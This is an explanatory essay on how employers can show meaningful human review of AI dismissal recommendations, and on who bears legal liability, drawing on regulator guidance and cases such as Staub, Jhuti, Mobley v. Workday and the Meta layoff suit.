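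An employer can also be faulted over a review that took place if it cannot show what the reviewer did. The Dutch tax authority summarised its privacy regulator's concerns in a reply published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication service. One concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when software selected someone, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly ruled against Uber because the company could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

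The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), advises organisations to record how a human was involved. Under the draft, a human should be involved in every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

### The reviewer's own reasoning

An approver can write down her provisional view before she opens the AI's recommendation. She then has a record of what she thought without it to compare with her final decision. If she wrote "final warning" on Monday and approved a dismissal on Tuesday, she should be able to name the fact that changed her mind.

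A written view also protects judgements that are hard to express as a number. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and thinks he lacks leadership skills. She may doubt herself when she learns that an algorithm gave him a nine for leadership based on his cover letter. A note of her first impression would remind her what it was based on. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the regulator's finished guidelines in July 2025.

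A provisional view can mislead, though, if the approver receives files only when the AI has recommended dismissal, because she then knows the recommendation before she opens the file. To avoid this, the employer can mix in files for which the AI recommended something milder or nothing. An approver who doesn't want to commit herself may also write "undecided" every time, which doesn't help show that she made the decision.

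Reasons written at the time of the decision are stronger evidence, especially if they cite facts that were not in the AI's output. In another of the Dutch regulator's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than his colleagues, and the assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A written note of the appointment would show that the assessor did more than forward the algorithm's output.

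ICO documents differ on whether a reviewer needs facts beyond the data the AI used. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates the UK's 2025 reform, warns that a review may not be meaningful enough if the reviewer can only use the same data as the AI. It suggests that reviewers might talk to the person concerned. But the 2026 draft treats an HR manager as meaningfully involved if they review data from the clocking-in system before warning an employee for lateness. That may be enough for a warning, which an employer can withdraw if it later learns that the employee had a dental appointment. Before a dismissal, an employer would be wise to follow the older guidance.

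An approver may cite a fact from outside the AI's recommendation that played no part in her decision. For example, "He has been with us for six years" is easy to copy from a personnel file. A tribunal can ask her what she would have done if he had been there for six months. If she would have done the same, the fact is weak evidence of how she reasoned.

Reasons are also weaker evidence the later they are given. NDTV quotes Petersson as explaining that the lab accepted Luna's recommendation because a human "would have fired this person much earlier". People at the lab may well have thought this when they decided, but an interview after the dismissal can't prove that they did.

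The approver's reasons should cover the options they rejected. For decisions that software makes alone, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that organisations keep an audit trail of the key decision points and understand why their system rejected any alternatives it considered. A person who chooses dismissal over a final warning should be able to explain at least as much.

### What the worker said

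The worker's account is often the best source of facts from outside the AI system, and it is hard for the employer to invent because the worker can contradict it. A useful record contains what the worker said, what the approver did to check it and what difference it made. A note that reads "He said the bus was late" shows only that someone listened. If the record also shows that the approver checked the bus company's notices and removed two late arrivals from the count, the account evidently affected her thinking.

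A record of a meeting can still mislead. The employer may have decided before the meeting, or given the worker an hour's notice and no copy of the evidence. The manager's summary may also omit awkward details. Letting the worker correct the notes, and keeping those corrections even where the manager disagrees, prevents much of this false impression.

Approvers should limit how much they ask. The Dutch regulator points out that a request for more information can itself be unpleasant for the person concerned, and that data protection law restricts what an employer may collect. An approver who accepts a medical reason for lateness may only need to record that HR saw proof of an appointment, without the diagnosis.

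### Power to refuse and time to read

A policy that lets approvers reject recommendations shows that they have formal authority. Past rejections that took effect are better evidence that they can use it, particularly if the cases were similar and the approver was not penalised. The Dutch regulator gives the hypothetical example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those assessors may have full formal authority, so a tribunal that read only the policy would be misled. It should also see the targets, bonus rules and emails that reached the approver.

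The time an approver had a file open is useful mainly for showing that she did not read all of it. Suppose a file has 10,000 words and the approver reads 250 words a minute, so she needs about 40 minutes to read it once. If the log shows that she opened the file 90 seconds before approving the dismissal, and she had no other copy, she did not read it all. But having the file open for an hour would not prove that she read it, because she may have been doing something else.

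An approver who opens a file only briefly may still have considered the case properly. She may have read the file on paper the day before or spent an hour discussing it with HR, and the employer should check for this before accusing her of rubber-stamping. Approvers who learn that they are being timed can also leave files open for longer.

### Prompts and model versions

A tribunal needs every prompt, including those that produced an unwelcome answer, because the last answer alone may not show how someone obtained it. Press accounts of the dismissal at Andon Market show how much a summary can leave out. The Next Web omits that Luna first proposed a warning, so its readers would think Luna proposed dismissal as soon as it saw the rules. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* includes the warning, but in its version someone got a harsher answer by asking Luna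 to think more carefully about whether the worker was suitable, without giving it any new facts. Business2Community also mentions the offline conversations, which are the only legitimate reason for the change that appears in any of the three accounts. An employer that kept a summary instead of the exact messages could not show which of these had happened.

Even a complete chat log may leave out hidden instructions from the vendor, notes the AI retrieved from its memory, or other wordings a manager tried on her own phone. *When Algorithms Make the Call* is an account by JAMS, a US mediation and arbitration company, of a panel it held. One speaker, Ivie Serioux, advised employers to compare digital evidence with system logs, access records, metadata and witnesses, so that they can demonstrate how they know what happened. She was mainly concerned about faked audio and images, but the advice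 suits chat logs too, since anyone can edit a screenshot.

An investigator needs the model's name and version to repeat the request. Even with the right version, one answer that matches the log doesn't prove that the log is accurate, because a language model's answers vary. The version also matters because a system's error rate can change when the vendor updates it, so an approver who learned to trust last year's version may know little about this year's. Neither the name nor the version proves anything about the approver by itself.

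Someone in the firm has to make sure that this evidence exists. *Making AI-supported HR decisions accountable* (Zhang, 2026) offers HR leaders a five-step playbook. The first step is to give every decision a named owner. Managers should then ask better questions, which can improve the prompts, and add context that the system lacks. The last two steps are to account for overrides and to explain decisions to employees in human terms, so that they get reasons they can dispute. The paper is a viewpoint article that does not test the playbook, so it does not show that firms that follow it make better decisions or win more cases.

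The step about overrides should also cover cases where the reviewer accepts the AI's recommendation. If a firm asked for an explanation only when a reviewer rejected the recommendation, agreeing would be less work. Under the ICO's older guidance, reviewers should be able to explain acceptances as well.

### How much an override rate proves

The ICO's older guidance also says that a key part of monitoring is analysing how often reviewers reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone doesn't prove this, because the AI may usually be right.

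Suppose a share *q* of recommendations is wrong. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Her override rate is then

*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*

A hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.8) and never overturns a right one (*f* = 0). If errors occur independently, the chance that she overrides none of 200 recommendations is (1 − 0.8*q*)²⁰⁰, where *q* is the probability that a recommendation is wrong. This chance depends heavily on *q*.

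| Share of recommendations that are wrong (invented) | Overrides to expect in 200 cases | Chance of no override |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.03% |

A reviewer who approves everything never overrides the AI, whatever its error rate. If the error rate is 5%, a record of 200 approvals and no overrides is about 3,500 times as likely to come from that reviewer as from the careful one. At 1% it is five times as likely, which is a reason for suspicion but far from proof. At 0.1% it is hardly more likely. A tribunal that doesn't know the error rate therefore can't tell how much the lack of overrides proves.

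An employer that explains a long run without overrides by claiming its AI is almost always right should have to show how it knows. It could have someone independent investigate a random sample of recommendations and speak to the workers concerned. Successful appeals are a less reliable measure of the AI's errors, since many workers never appeal. Errors may also come in clusters. For example, one outdated rota can cause wrong recommendations for a whole shift, with no errors for the rest of the year. A careful reviewer could therefore go longer without an override than the table indicates.

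A healthy-looking override rate can also be misleading. If ten of 200 recommendations are wrong, a careful reviewer overturns about eight of those ten and none of the others. A colleague who rejects 4% of recommendations at random also overturns about eight, but on average catches fewer than one of the wrong ones. The employer therefore has to look at which recommendations each reviewer rejected and why. If it sets a 4% target, reviewers will probably meet it whether or not they read the files.

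A high rate of overruled recommendations may reflect a bad system more than a good reviewer. In its guidance on safeguards, the ICO suggests that an organisation look for problems in its system if reviewers regularly change automated decisions after people challenge them.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An employer can learn more about *d* by giving reviewers test files that contain errors it already knows about. One file might count a worker's approved leave as absence, and another might include a colleague's complaints. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

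Test files help because the employer doesn't have to wait for the AI to make a mistake. The careful reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, would miss five in a row about 0.03% of the time. Five missed test files are therefore about as strong a sign of trouble as 200 real cases without an override when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. The employer should also include some test files in which the recommendation is sound, to estimate *f*. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looked like a test.

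Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her score is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The score also covers only the kinds of errors the employer planted, so a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong names may still accept an unfair sales target.

A more serious limit is that reviewers can't interview a fictional worker, and asking the packer was the surest way to discover that her rota was outdated. Unless someone plays the worker, the test measures only how well reviewers read files. Reviewers may also be unusually careful if they know a test is under way. The employer can tell them that some files are tests without revealing which ones, provided it can reliably remove those files before anyone acts on the results.

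A good score shows that a reviewer can find errors when she looks for them, but it does not prove that she examined a particular case, and the worker's lawyer will ask whether she did.

### Two records of one dismissal

In this invented example, a garden centre's AI system recommends dismissing an employee called Reyes for lateness, and the operations director, Novak, agrees. This record would fail:

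> *14 September, 16:52.* The AI system recommends dismissing Reyes for 14 late arrivals since 1 June. I have carefully reviewed the recommendation and all relevant information, considered the alternatives and concluded that dismissal is appropriate. A human made the final decision. J. Novak

This one would stand:

> *9 September, before opening the AI's recommendation.* I read the clock-in times, the rota and the warning letters. Provisional view: probably dismissal, unless Reyes has a good reason for being late since his final warning on 3 August.
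>
> *10 September.* The AI recommends dismissal for 14 late arrivals since 1 June. According to the rota, Reyes had swapped two of those shifts with a colleague in June. That leaves 12, five of them since the final warning.
>
> *11 September.* HR and I met Reyes. He said a rail strike made him late for two of the five shifts. The rail company's notices confirm this, so I am ignoring those two. We had already moved his start from 8:00 to 8:30 on 3 August because of his trains. He was late three more times after that, by 20 to 50 minutes, and gave no reason. He has read and corrected HR's notes.
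>
> *14 September.* I have decided to dismiss Reyes with notice. I considered a second final warning, but the first one and the later start made too little difference. I offered him the afternoon shift and he turned it down. I could have refused the recommendation without anyone's consent, as I did in files 6 and 11 this year. Attached: HR's notes, the full exchange with the AI, and the model's name and version. J. Novak

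Everything specific in the failed record comes from the AI. The record would fit any worker in the firm if you changed the name and the number. Novak claims to have reviewed "all relevant information", but the tribunal has to find out whether she did. She mentions alternatives without naming one.

Reyes's lawyer can check many of the details in Novak's longer record. The lawyer can compare the swapped shifts with the rota and ask Reyes whether Novak offered him the afternoon shift. Novak also reduced the AI's count of late arrivals from 14 to ten and based her decision mainly on the three that followed the final warning. Someone who had merely accepted the recommendation would have had no reason to do that work. However, both records would count as agreement with the AI in the firm's statistics.

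The longer record has weaknesses. Reyes can argue that Novak had nearly made up her mind on 9 September, before she heard him. Files 6 and 11 are weak evidence if they concerned something quite different, such as a computer fault. A tribunal might also think that three late arrivals in six weeks do not justify dismissal, but it would then be criticising a decision it accepts Novak made.

### Objections to keeping records

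Novak could have written the longer record in October, after Reyes sued. A system that timestamps each entry and keeps earlier versions makes this much harder. Evidence from other people helps more, because Novak would need HR's help to fake its notes and Reyes's help to fake the corrections to the meeting notes.

Novak could also have asked a chatbot to write her record. Language models can produce a provisional view, a change of mind and a thoughtful paragraph about alternatives in seconds, so a well-written explanation is no longer good evidence that a person did the reasoning. A tribunal should rely on facts it can check elsewhere and on how well Novak answers questions without the record in front of her. An approver who uses AI to tidy her notes has not necessarily done anything wrong, but she should keep the originals. If her records for twelve workers share the same sentences, she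 will struggle to persuade anyone that she thought about each worker.

Logging can also become a formality. If a form has thirty compulsory boxes, approvers will write whatever gets it accepted. A short form is better, with questions whose answers should differ from case to case, such as what the worker said, what the approver checked, and why a warning was not enough. Someone should occasionally discuss a finished record with the approver, because people take little care over forms that no one reads.

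If recording each decision takes half an hour, an employer that dismisses five people a year spends two and a half hours on records. A company that ends 10,000 contracts would need 5,000 hours, and its managers would be under great pressure to take shortcuts. In the UK, that company could instead automate the decisions openly, with the legal safeguards, because the ICO lets employers choose between that and meaningful human involvement in each case. Where the law requires a person to decide or to corroborate the AI's output, as California's SB 947 will for some dismissals, the company has to spend the hours or use the system less.

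An employer with a vague record has little to show that a person made the decision, which is a poor position if the employer has the burden of proof. Employers' lawyers may worry most that a detailed record will help other workers' lawyers. Novak's record, for example, shows that the AI miscounted. According to JAMS, insurers that cover employment claims now ask whether humans review AI output, and another of its speakers, Kristine D'Amato, named the failure to document oversight as one of three acute risks. JAMS makes its money from disputes, so it has some interest in the subject, but insurers have their own money at stake.

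A detailed record of the reviewer's reasoning makes her the easiest person to blame, while the people who chose the system and set her workload may leave no trace in the file. The record should therefore include the conditions she worked under: how many cases she had that day, what information she asked for and did not get, and any instructions from her superiors. If Novak had forty files to review in one afternoon, she should write that down before she signs and send a copy to whoever assigned them.

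## Who answers for the dismissal, and to whom

Novak's longer record might convince a tribunal that she herself decided to dismiss Reyes. If the tribunal then found the dismissal unfair, the garden centre would owe him compensation because it employed him. It would also owe him compensation if Novak had approved the AI's recommendation without reading it. Proof that a person made the decision can show which rules an employer followed or broke, but it seldom changes who pays. Whoever pays may not be able to explain the decision.

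### Why liability stays with the employer

A worker who claims unfair dismissal brings the claim against her employer, the other party to the employment contract. Discrimination claims also start with the employer. A firm acts through its managers, and the law generally treats what they do at work as the firm's own conduct. Employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring to a third party, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in the Workday case.

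An employer probably can't avoid responsibility for a dismissal by blaming its software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled. The Canadian tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The decision concerned a small consumer claim and doesn't bind employment courts, but a system that recommends dismissals, like the chatbot, is not a legal person.

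This arrangement helps the worker. The woman whom the insurer ranked low because of her maternity leave can sue without first finding out whether HR or the vendor should have corrected the figures. The insurer also chose the software, saves money by using it and can stop using it. The drawback, which Nissenbaum warned about, is that a company can pay without anyone explaining what went wrong.

An employee can sue the right party and still lose. The Andon Market employee worked in California, where employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so proof that the lab followed poor advice from Luna would not win the case by itself. The employee would need evidence of something unlawful, such as discrimination or retaliation, and no report suggests either.

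### Advice from a biased supervisor

Courts have long dealt with honest decision-makers who relied on bad advice from other people. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the dismissal of Staub, a hospital technician who also served in the Army Reserve. There was evidence that two of his supervisors resented the time this took. One gave him a written warning, which he said relied on a rule that did not exist, and the other later reported that he had disobeyed the warning. The head of HR read his file, relied on the report and dismissed him. Staub did not claim that she was hostile to military service herself. But when he complained that the first supervisor had made up the warning, she never asked that supervisor about it.

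The Court held that an employer is liable under the law protecting military service if three things are true:

1. A supervisor acted out of hostility to the worker's service.
2. The supervisor intended the act to lead to a penalty such as dismissal.
3. The act was a proximate cause of the penalty, meaning a cause that is not too remote.

The hospital argued that an independent review by HR should protect it from liability. The Court refused to make that a general rule. An employer is not liable if the review leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. It may still be liable if the reviewer reads the whole file but takes the biased report into account without establishing that the dismissal was fully justified apart from it.

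Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019), a British case, involved a more elaborate deception. Kamaljeet Jhuti told her line manager that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then falsely made her performance look poor. Royal Mail asked another manager to decide whether to keep her. That manager never met Jhuti, accepted the line manager's account in good faith and dismissed her for poor performance.

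British law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it is that the worker reported wrongdoing. The UK Supreme Court has held that this can apply even when the decision-maker did not have that reason in mind. If someone above the employee decides she should go and hides the reason behind an invented one, which the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason counts as the reason for the dismissal. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), a discrimination case, the Court of Appeal instead held that if the person who acted on a biased report was innocent, the worker should complain about the report itself. The employer can be liable under either approach, but a worker who challenges only the dismissal may lose a discrimination claim.

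### Does the same logic apply to an AI?

There is a good argument that the reasoning in Staub extends to AI recommendations. An AI recommendation plays the same role in a dismissal as the supervisor's report did in that case. It reaches a decision-maker who knows less about the worker, and it affects what she thinks before she opens the file. If an employer could avoid liability by placing an honest reviewer after a biased system, it would have a strong incentive to keep the reviewer ignorant. The Court's treatment of independent reviews also fits AI well, because a reviewer who confirms a score by checking the data behind it has not established that the dismissal was justified apart from the score.

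The argument against extending Staub to AI is that two of its three conditions concern the supervisor's motive and intention. A system that counts maternity leave as months without sales has no hostility towards mothers. Even if a language model can have something like an aim, nobody has a reliable way to prove it in court, since the model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. Staub also relied on supervisors being agents to whom the employer had given power. Jhuti is even harder to extend, because it requires someone senior to the employee to have hidden their real reason for wanting the dismissal.

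Staub's reasoning about causation therefore applies to an AI recommendation, but its reasoning about motive does not. This matters less than it seems, for two reasons. First, a person with an unlawful motive may have influenced the AI. If the hotel receptionist had reported blocked fire exits, for example, and the manager had kept prompting the chatbot until it recommended dismissing him, the recommendation would only reflect her wish. A British tribunal could look for her hidden reason, as in Jhuti, provided she was above him in the hierarchy. In that case, head office's honest approval would not protect the hotel.

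Much of discrimination law does not require hostility. In 1978 the US Supreme Court found that Los Angeles had unlawfully made female employees pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The city's rule treated women differently for being women, even though the city bore them no ill will. American law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. The worker then needs figures about the outcome and does not have to prove intent by a supervisor or a model.

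### When the manager is personally liable

An approver who fears that a court will take her house can usually relax, but it depends on the claim.

| Claim | Can the worker sue the manager personally? |
|---|---|
| US: federal race, sex or age discrimination in employment | No, under the Ninth Circuit's case law, which covers California |
| US: interference with family or medical leave | Often, if the manager had enough control over the leave or the dismissal |
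| California: workplace harassment | Yes |
| UK: unfair dismissal | No |
| UK: discrimination | Yes, usually alongside the employer |
| UK: dismissal for reporting wrongdoing | Yes, in some cases |

In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave two reasons why supervisors are not personally liable under federal employment discrimination laws. First, Congress had exempted small employers from these laws, so it could hardly have meant to expose individuals to liability. Second, an employer that has to pay will soon correct the employee who caused the loss. The second reason assumes that correcting the employee will fix the problem. If a faulty system recommended the dismissal, reprimanding the manager who signed it will not prevent another faulty recommendation.

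The UK is less protective of managers. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that two directors were personally liable, along with their company, for dismissing a chief executive who had reported wrongdoing. The tribunal had awarded him more than £1.7 million. In discrimination claims, though, British law gives employees a defence if their employer told them their actions were lawful and they reasonably believed it. A line manager might rely on this defence if her head office assured her in writing that she could lawfully follow the system's rankings. It would be harder to show that her belief was reasonable if she had noticed that everyone on her list had recently been on leave.

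California's Labor Code requires an employer to cover losses that an employee suffers by obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful.

For most managers, internal discipline is the greater risk. An employer can reprimand or demote the approver whether or not she is liable to anyone, and the court that hears the worker's case will rarely examine how the employer treated her. Discipline is fair if the approver had the file, the time to read it and the power to refuse, but read nothing. It is much harder to defend if the approver was the night supervisor whose device had only a "Confirm" button. If he was dismissed in Britain and had enough service, he could claim unfair dismissal, and the company would have to explain to a tribunal why it dismissed him for confirming a decision when it had given him no way to refuse.

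### The supplier: Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering whether the company that built the software can also be liable. The leading case, Mobley v. Workday, concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no one read the application.

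Workday argued that it only supplies software and that these laws don't cover it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue because federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Her reasoning went as follows:

1. A third party can be an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform.
2. Rejecting applicants, or choosing who advances, is such a function.
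3. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's tools do this by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and do not merely apply criteria that its customers set.
4. It makes no difference that software performs the function, because the law looks at what the employer delegated and not at how the agent does it.

At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who knew nothing of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be unless the vendor counted as their agent. Lin sided with Mobley only in part. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but let his disparate impact claims proceed.

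In May 2025 she gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action for age discrimination. It covers people aged forty and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools did not recommend. Certification at this stage lets lawyers notify possible members, who must then choose to join. It required only that the applicants be similar enough in the relevant way, which here meant that the same recommendation system assessed them. Workday can ask the court to undo the certification once there is more evidence. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period.

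The ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which claims the plaintiffs could pursue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that such an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She also allowed a disability claim by a woman who, according to HR Dive, has asthma and has survived cancer. The woman alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness such as medical leave.

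The plaintiffs had added a new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff. Lin threw out both because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them. She did not decide whether the tools discriminate, whether Workday acted as an agent or whether anyone is owed money. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday take a separate question straight to the appeals court: whether federal age discrimination law allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Workday denies the allegations.

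None of these rulings concerns a dismissal, but their reasoning could apply to one. Lin's 2024 order mentions firing among the decisions that employers might otherwise hand to software and so escape the law. On that reasoning, a vendor whose product ranks staff for redundancy seems a plausible agent of the employer. The vendor's best reply is that the customer's managers decide, which is stronger if they do more than accept the ranking. The supplier of a general-purpose language model is a less plausible agent. No published account suggests, for example, that Andon Labs delegated personnel decisions to Anthropic.

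A supplier can also be sued without having to reveal much. In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. An employer that expects to explain a system's errors should therefore get test results from the vendor before buying the system.

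European workers will find it hard to sue a supplier under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not lost wages on their own.

### What a contract can shift

Employers often try to protect themselves through their contract with the vendor, which may include an indemnity, a promise to cover the employer's losses. Suppose a court orders a retailer to pay a dismissed worker €60,000 after a scoring error, and the vendor's indemnity is capped at one year's fee of €20,000. The retailer recovers €20,000 and bears the remaining €40,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the retailer may bear the full €60,000. In either case, the worker can claim the full sum from the retailer because she is not a party to its contract with the vendor.

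A contract may also protect the vendor by having the customer promise to make every employment decision itself and to cover the vendor's losses if a worker sues. Such a clause may determine who pays. It would not settle whether the vendor was an agent if its software in fact rejects people without a human deciding, because the court in Mobley looked at the function the software performed.

A tribunal that asks why the retailer dismissed this worker will not accept an indemnity as an explanation. Other clauses, which are often cheaper, help the retailer explain its decision. They require the vendor to disclose what data a score uses, keep old versions of the model, rerun a case with corrected figures and send someone who can answer questions at a hearing. A retailer that negotiates only over the cap may recover its money but be unable to explain the dismissal to the worker.

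### The lawsuit against Meta

Twenty-six anonymous Meta employees sued on 13 July 2026 over layoffs of about 8,000 people, a tenth of the company's workforce. All 26 had taken protected leave and had asked for or received adjustments for a disability, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). About half had taken leave for caregiving or pregnancy.

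The complaint alleges that Meta used internal AI systems to score and rank staff. These included an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents that tracked workers' messages and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. Meta also allegedly measured how much staff used AI. People on leave cannot build up such scores, so the workers say Meta penalised them for taking legally protected leave. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their claim that the layoff list did not come from the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Khaleej Times' *Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs* (2026) reports that the workers also accuse Meta of not running the bias tests that California and New York City rules require.

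Meta says that people, not AI, chose whom to dismiss. According to *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026), it filed a sworn statement from an HR director, Linh Doan, that business leaders made the choices using "documented, neutral criteria". Meta also denied considering workers' AI usage when selecting them or reviewing their performance.

If Doan is right, the claim that AI picked the workers fails, but her statement alone would not answer the complaint about leave. Managers who rank people by output over the past year apply a neutral criterion, but someone who spent five months of that year on leave with a new baby will still rank low. Disparate impact claims challenge neutral criteria of this kind. The employees could therefore be right about either the AI or the discrimination and wrong about the other.

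On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt Meta's layoffs. He accepted that the workers had raised "serious questions going to the merits", but held that money could later compensate for most of their losses, such as pay, health insurance and shares. Four of the workers held visas that Meta sponsored and might have to leave the United States within 60 days. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that the judge thought this harm probably could not be repaired. He ordered Meta to state how and why it had selected those four.

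The workers' main difficulty was that they had no evidence to rebut Meta's account. Orrick wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", and he felt bound to accept the account for lack of a rebuttal, according to Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*. Uber had to show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers had done, whereas Meta needed only a sworn statement at this early stage. But Orrick added that the workers must be able to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses during arbitration.

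At a hearing on 24 August, the judge said the workers were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction, because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably succeed. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. None of these steps settled whether Meta used AI to choose any of the workers it laid off.

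When they joined Meta, the employees agreed to arbitrate disputes individually, as most American workers do. An arbitrator is a forum in Bovens's sense, but the process is confidential. Christine Webber, a workers' lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that a worker who proved a system discriminatory could not share this with colleagues. Meta could in principle answer the same question privately in 26 arbitrations without giving the other dismissed workers an answer.

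### The right to an explanation

Workers in the EU can ask how an automated decision was made. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what explanation they should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, to explain it.

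Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

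Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access every time a trade secret is involved. The porter with a "conduct risk" score of 87 could cite this ruling if the hospital's vendor refused to describe its method.

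The right is tied to automated decisions, so if the administrator really made up her own mind, the hospital can argue that the porter has a right to a copy of his data but not to an account of the logic. Better human involvement would then leave him with less information about the score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act should reduce this difficulty. When a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, it gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, even if a person made the decision. Workers may have to wait to use this right until December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk employment systems apply. The Platform Work Directive will give couriers and drivers written reasons and a review, while the notice under California's SB 947 need not give reasons.

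### A hearing and an appeal

British law, by contrast, focuses mainly on how the employer treated the worker. In a misconduct case, a tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed that the worker was guilty, had reasonable grounds for this belief and had investigated reasonably. It then asks whether dismissal was among the responses open to a reasonable employer. An employer can pass this test even if it was wrong about the facts. If the packer's firm had asked about her hours and checked the rota carefully, but a forged document had misled it, the dismissal might have been fair. Since nobody asked her, it would be hard to call the investigation reasonable, however good the AI system usually is.

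The Acas Code sets out the steps that tribunals look for in cases of misconduct or poor performance. The employer should:

- establish the facts;
- tell the employee in writing what the problem is, with enough information to prepare an answer;
- hold a meeting at which she can respond, and let her bring a colleague or union representative;
- decide, and inform her in writing;
- offer an appeal.

Breaking the Code does not by itself make an employer liable. But if the employee wins, the tribunal can raise her compensation by up to 25% where the employer unreasonably ignored the Code, so an award of £20,000 could become £25,000. It can also reduce the award if the employee ignored the Code, for instance by not appealing.

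The Code predates language models, but its second step clearly affects how employers can use them. An employee who receives only a score cannot prepare an answer. She needs the incidents behind it, and if the decision-maker will see the AI's recommendation, the employee should see it too. Otherwise she cannot dispute the document that most influences the decision. Whoever hears the appeal has to look into what she says is wrong instead of just running the system again.

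The Code does not apply to redundancies, where rankings are most common, although tribunals still expect fair consultation and selection. An employee usually needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027. Self-employed couriers cannot bring the claim.

### Explaining a decision without seeing inside the model

Only one of the several questions a dismissal raises is about how the model reached its output, so an approver who cannot answer it can still give the worker most of what they need.

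She can say what information the system received and what it recommended, including any earlier, milder recommendation. She can list the facts she relied on, with dates, so that the worker can correct them. She can also explain why she chose dismissal over a warning or another post. She could not learn that reason from the model, however much access she had, because she made the choice herself.

How the output depended on the worker's data is harder, but the test that Kleinberg and his colleagues described for investigators, changing one fact and running the system again, can also produce an explanation for the worker. Take the insurer's redundancies. Suppose the woman who was on maternity leave had made 340 sales in the two years. The software divided them by 24 months and gave her 14.2 a month, and everyone below 16 was on the list. This explanation would tell her very little:

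> Our system assessed all staff objectively on two years of sales data. Your score fell within the range selected for redundancy.

This one would let her do something about it:

> The system divided your 340 sales by 24 months, which gave 14.2 a month. The cut-off was 16. You were on leave for seven of the 24 months. If we divide by the 17 months you worked, the figure is 20, and you would not have been selected.

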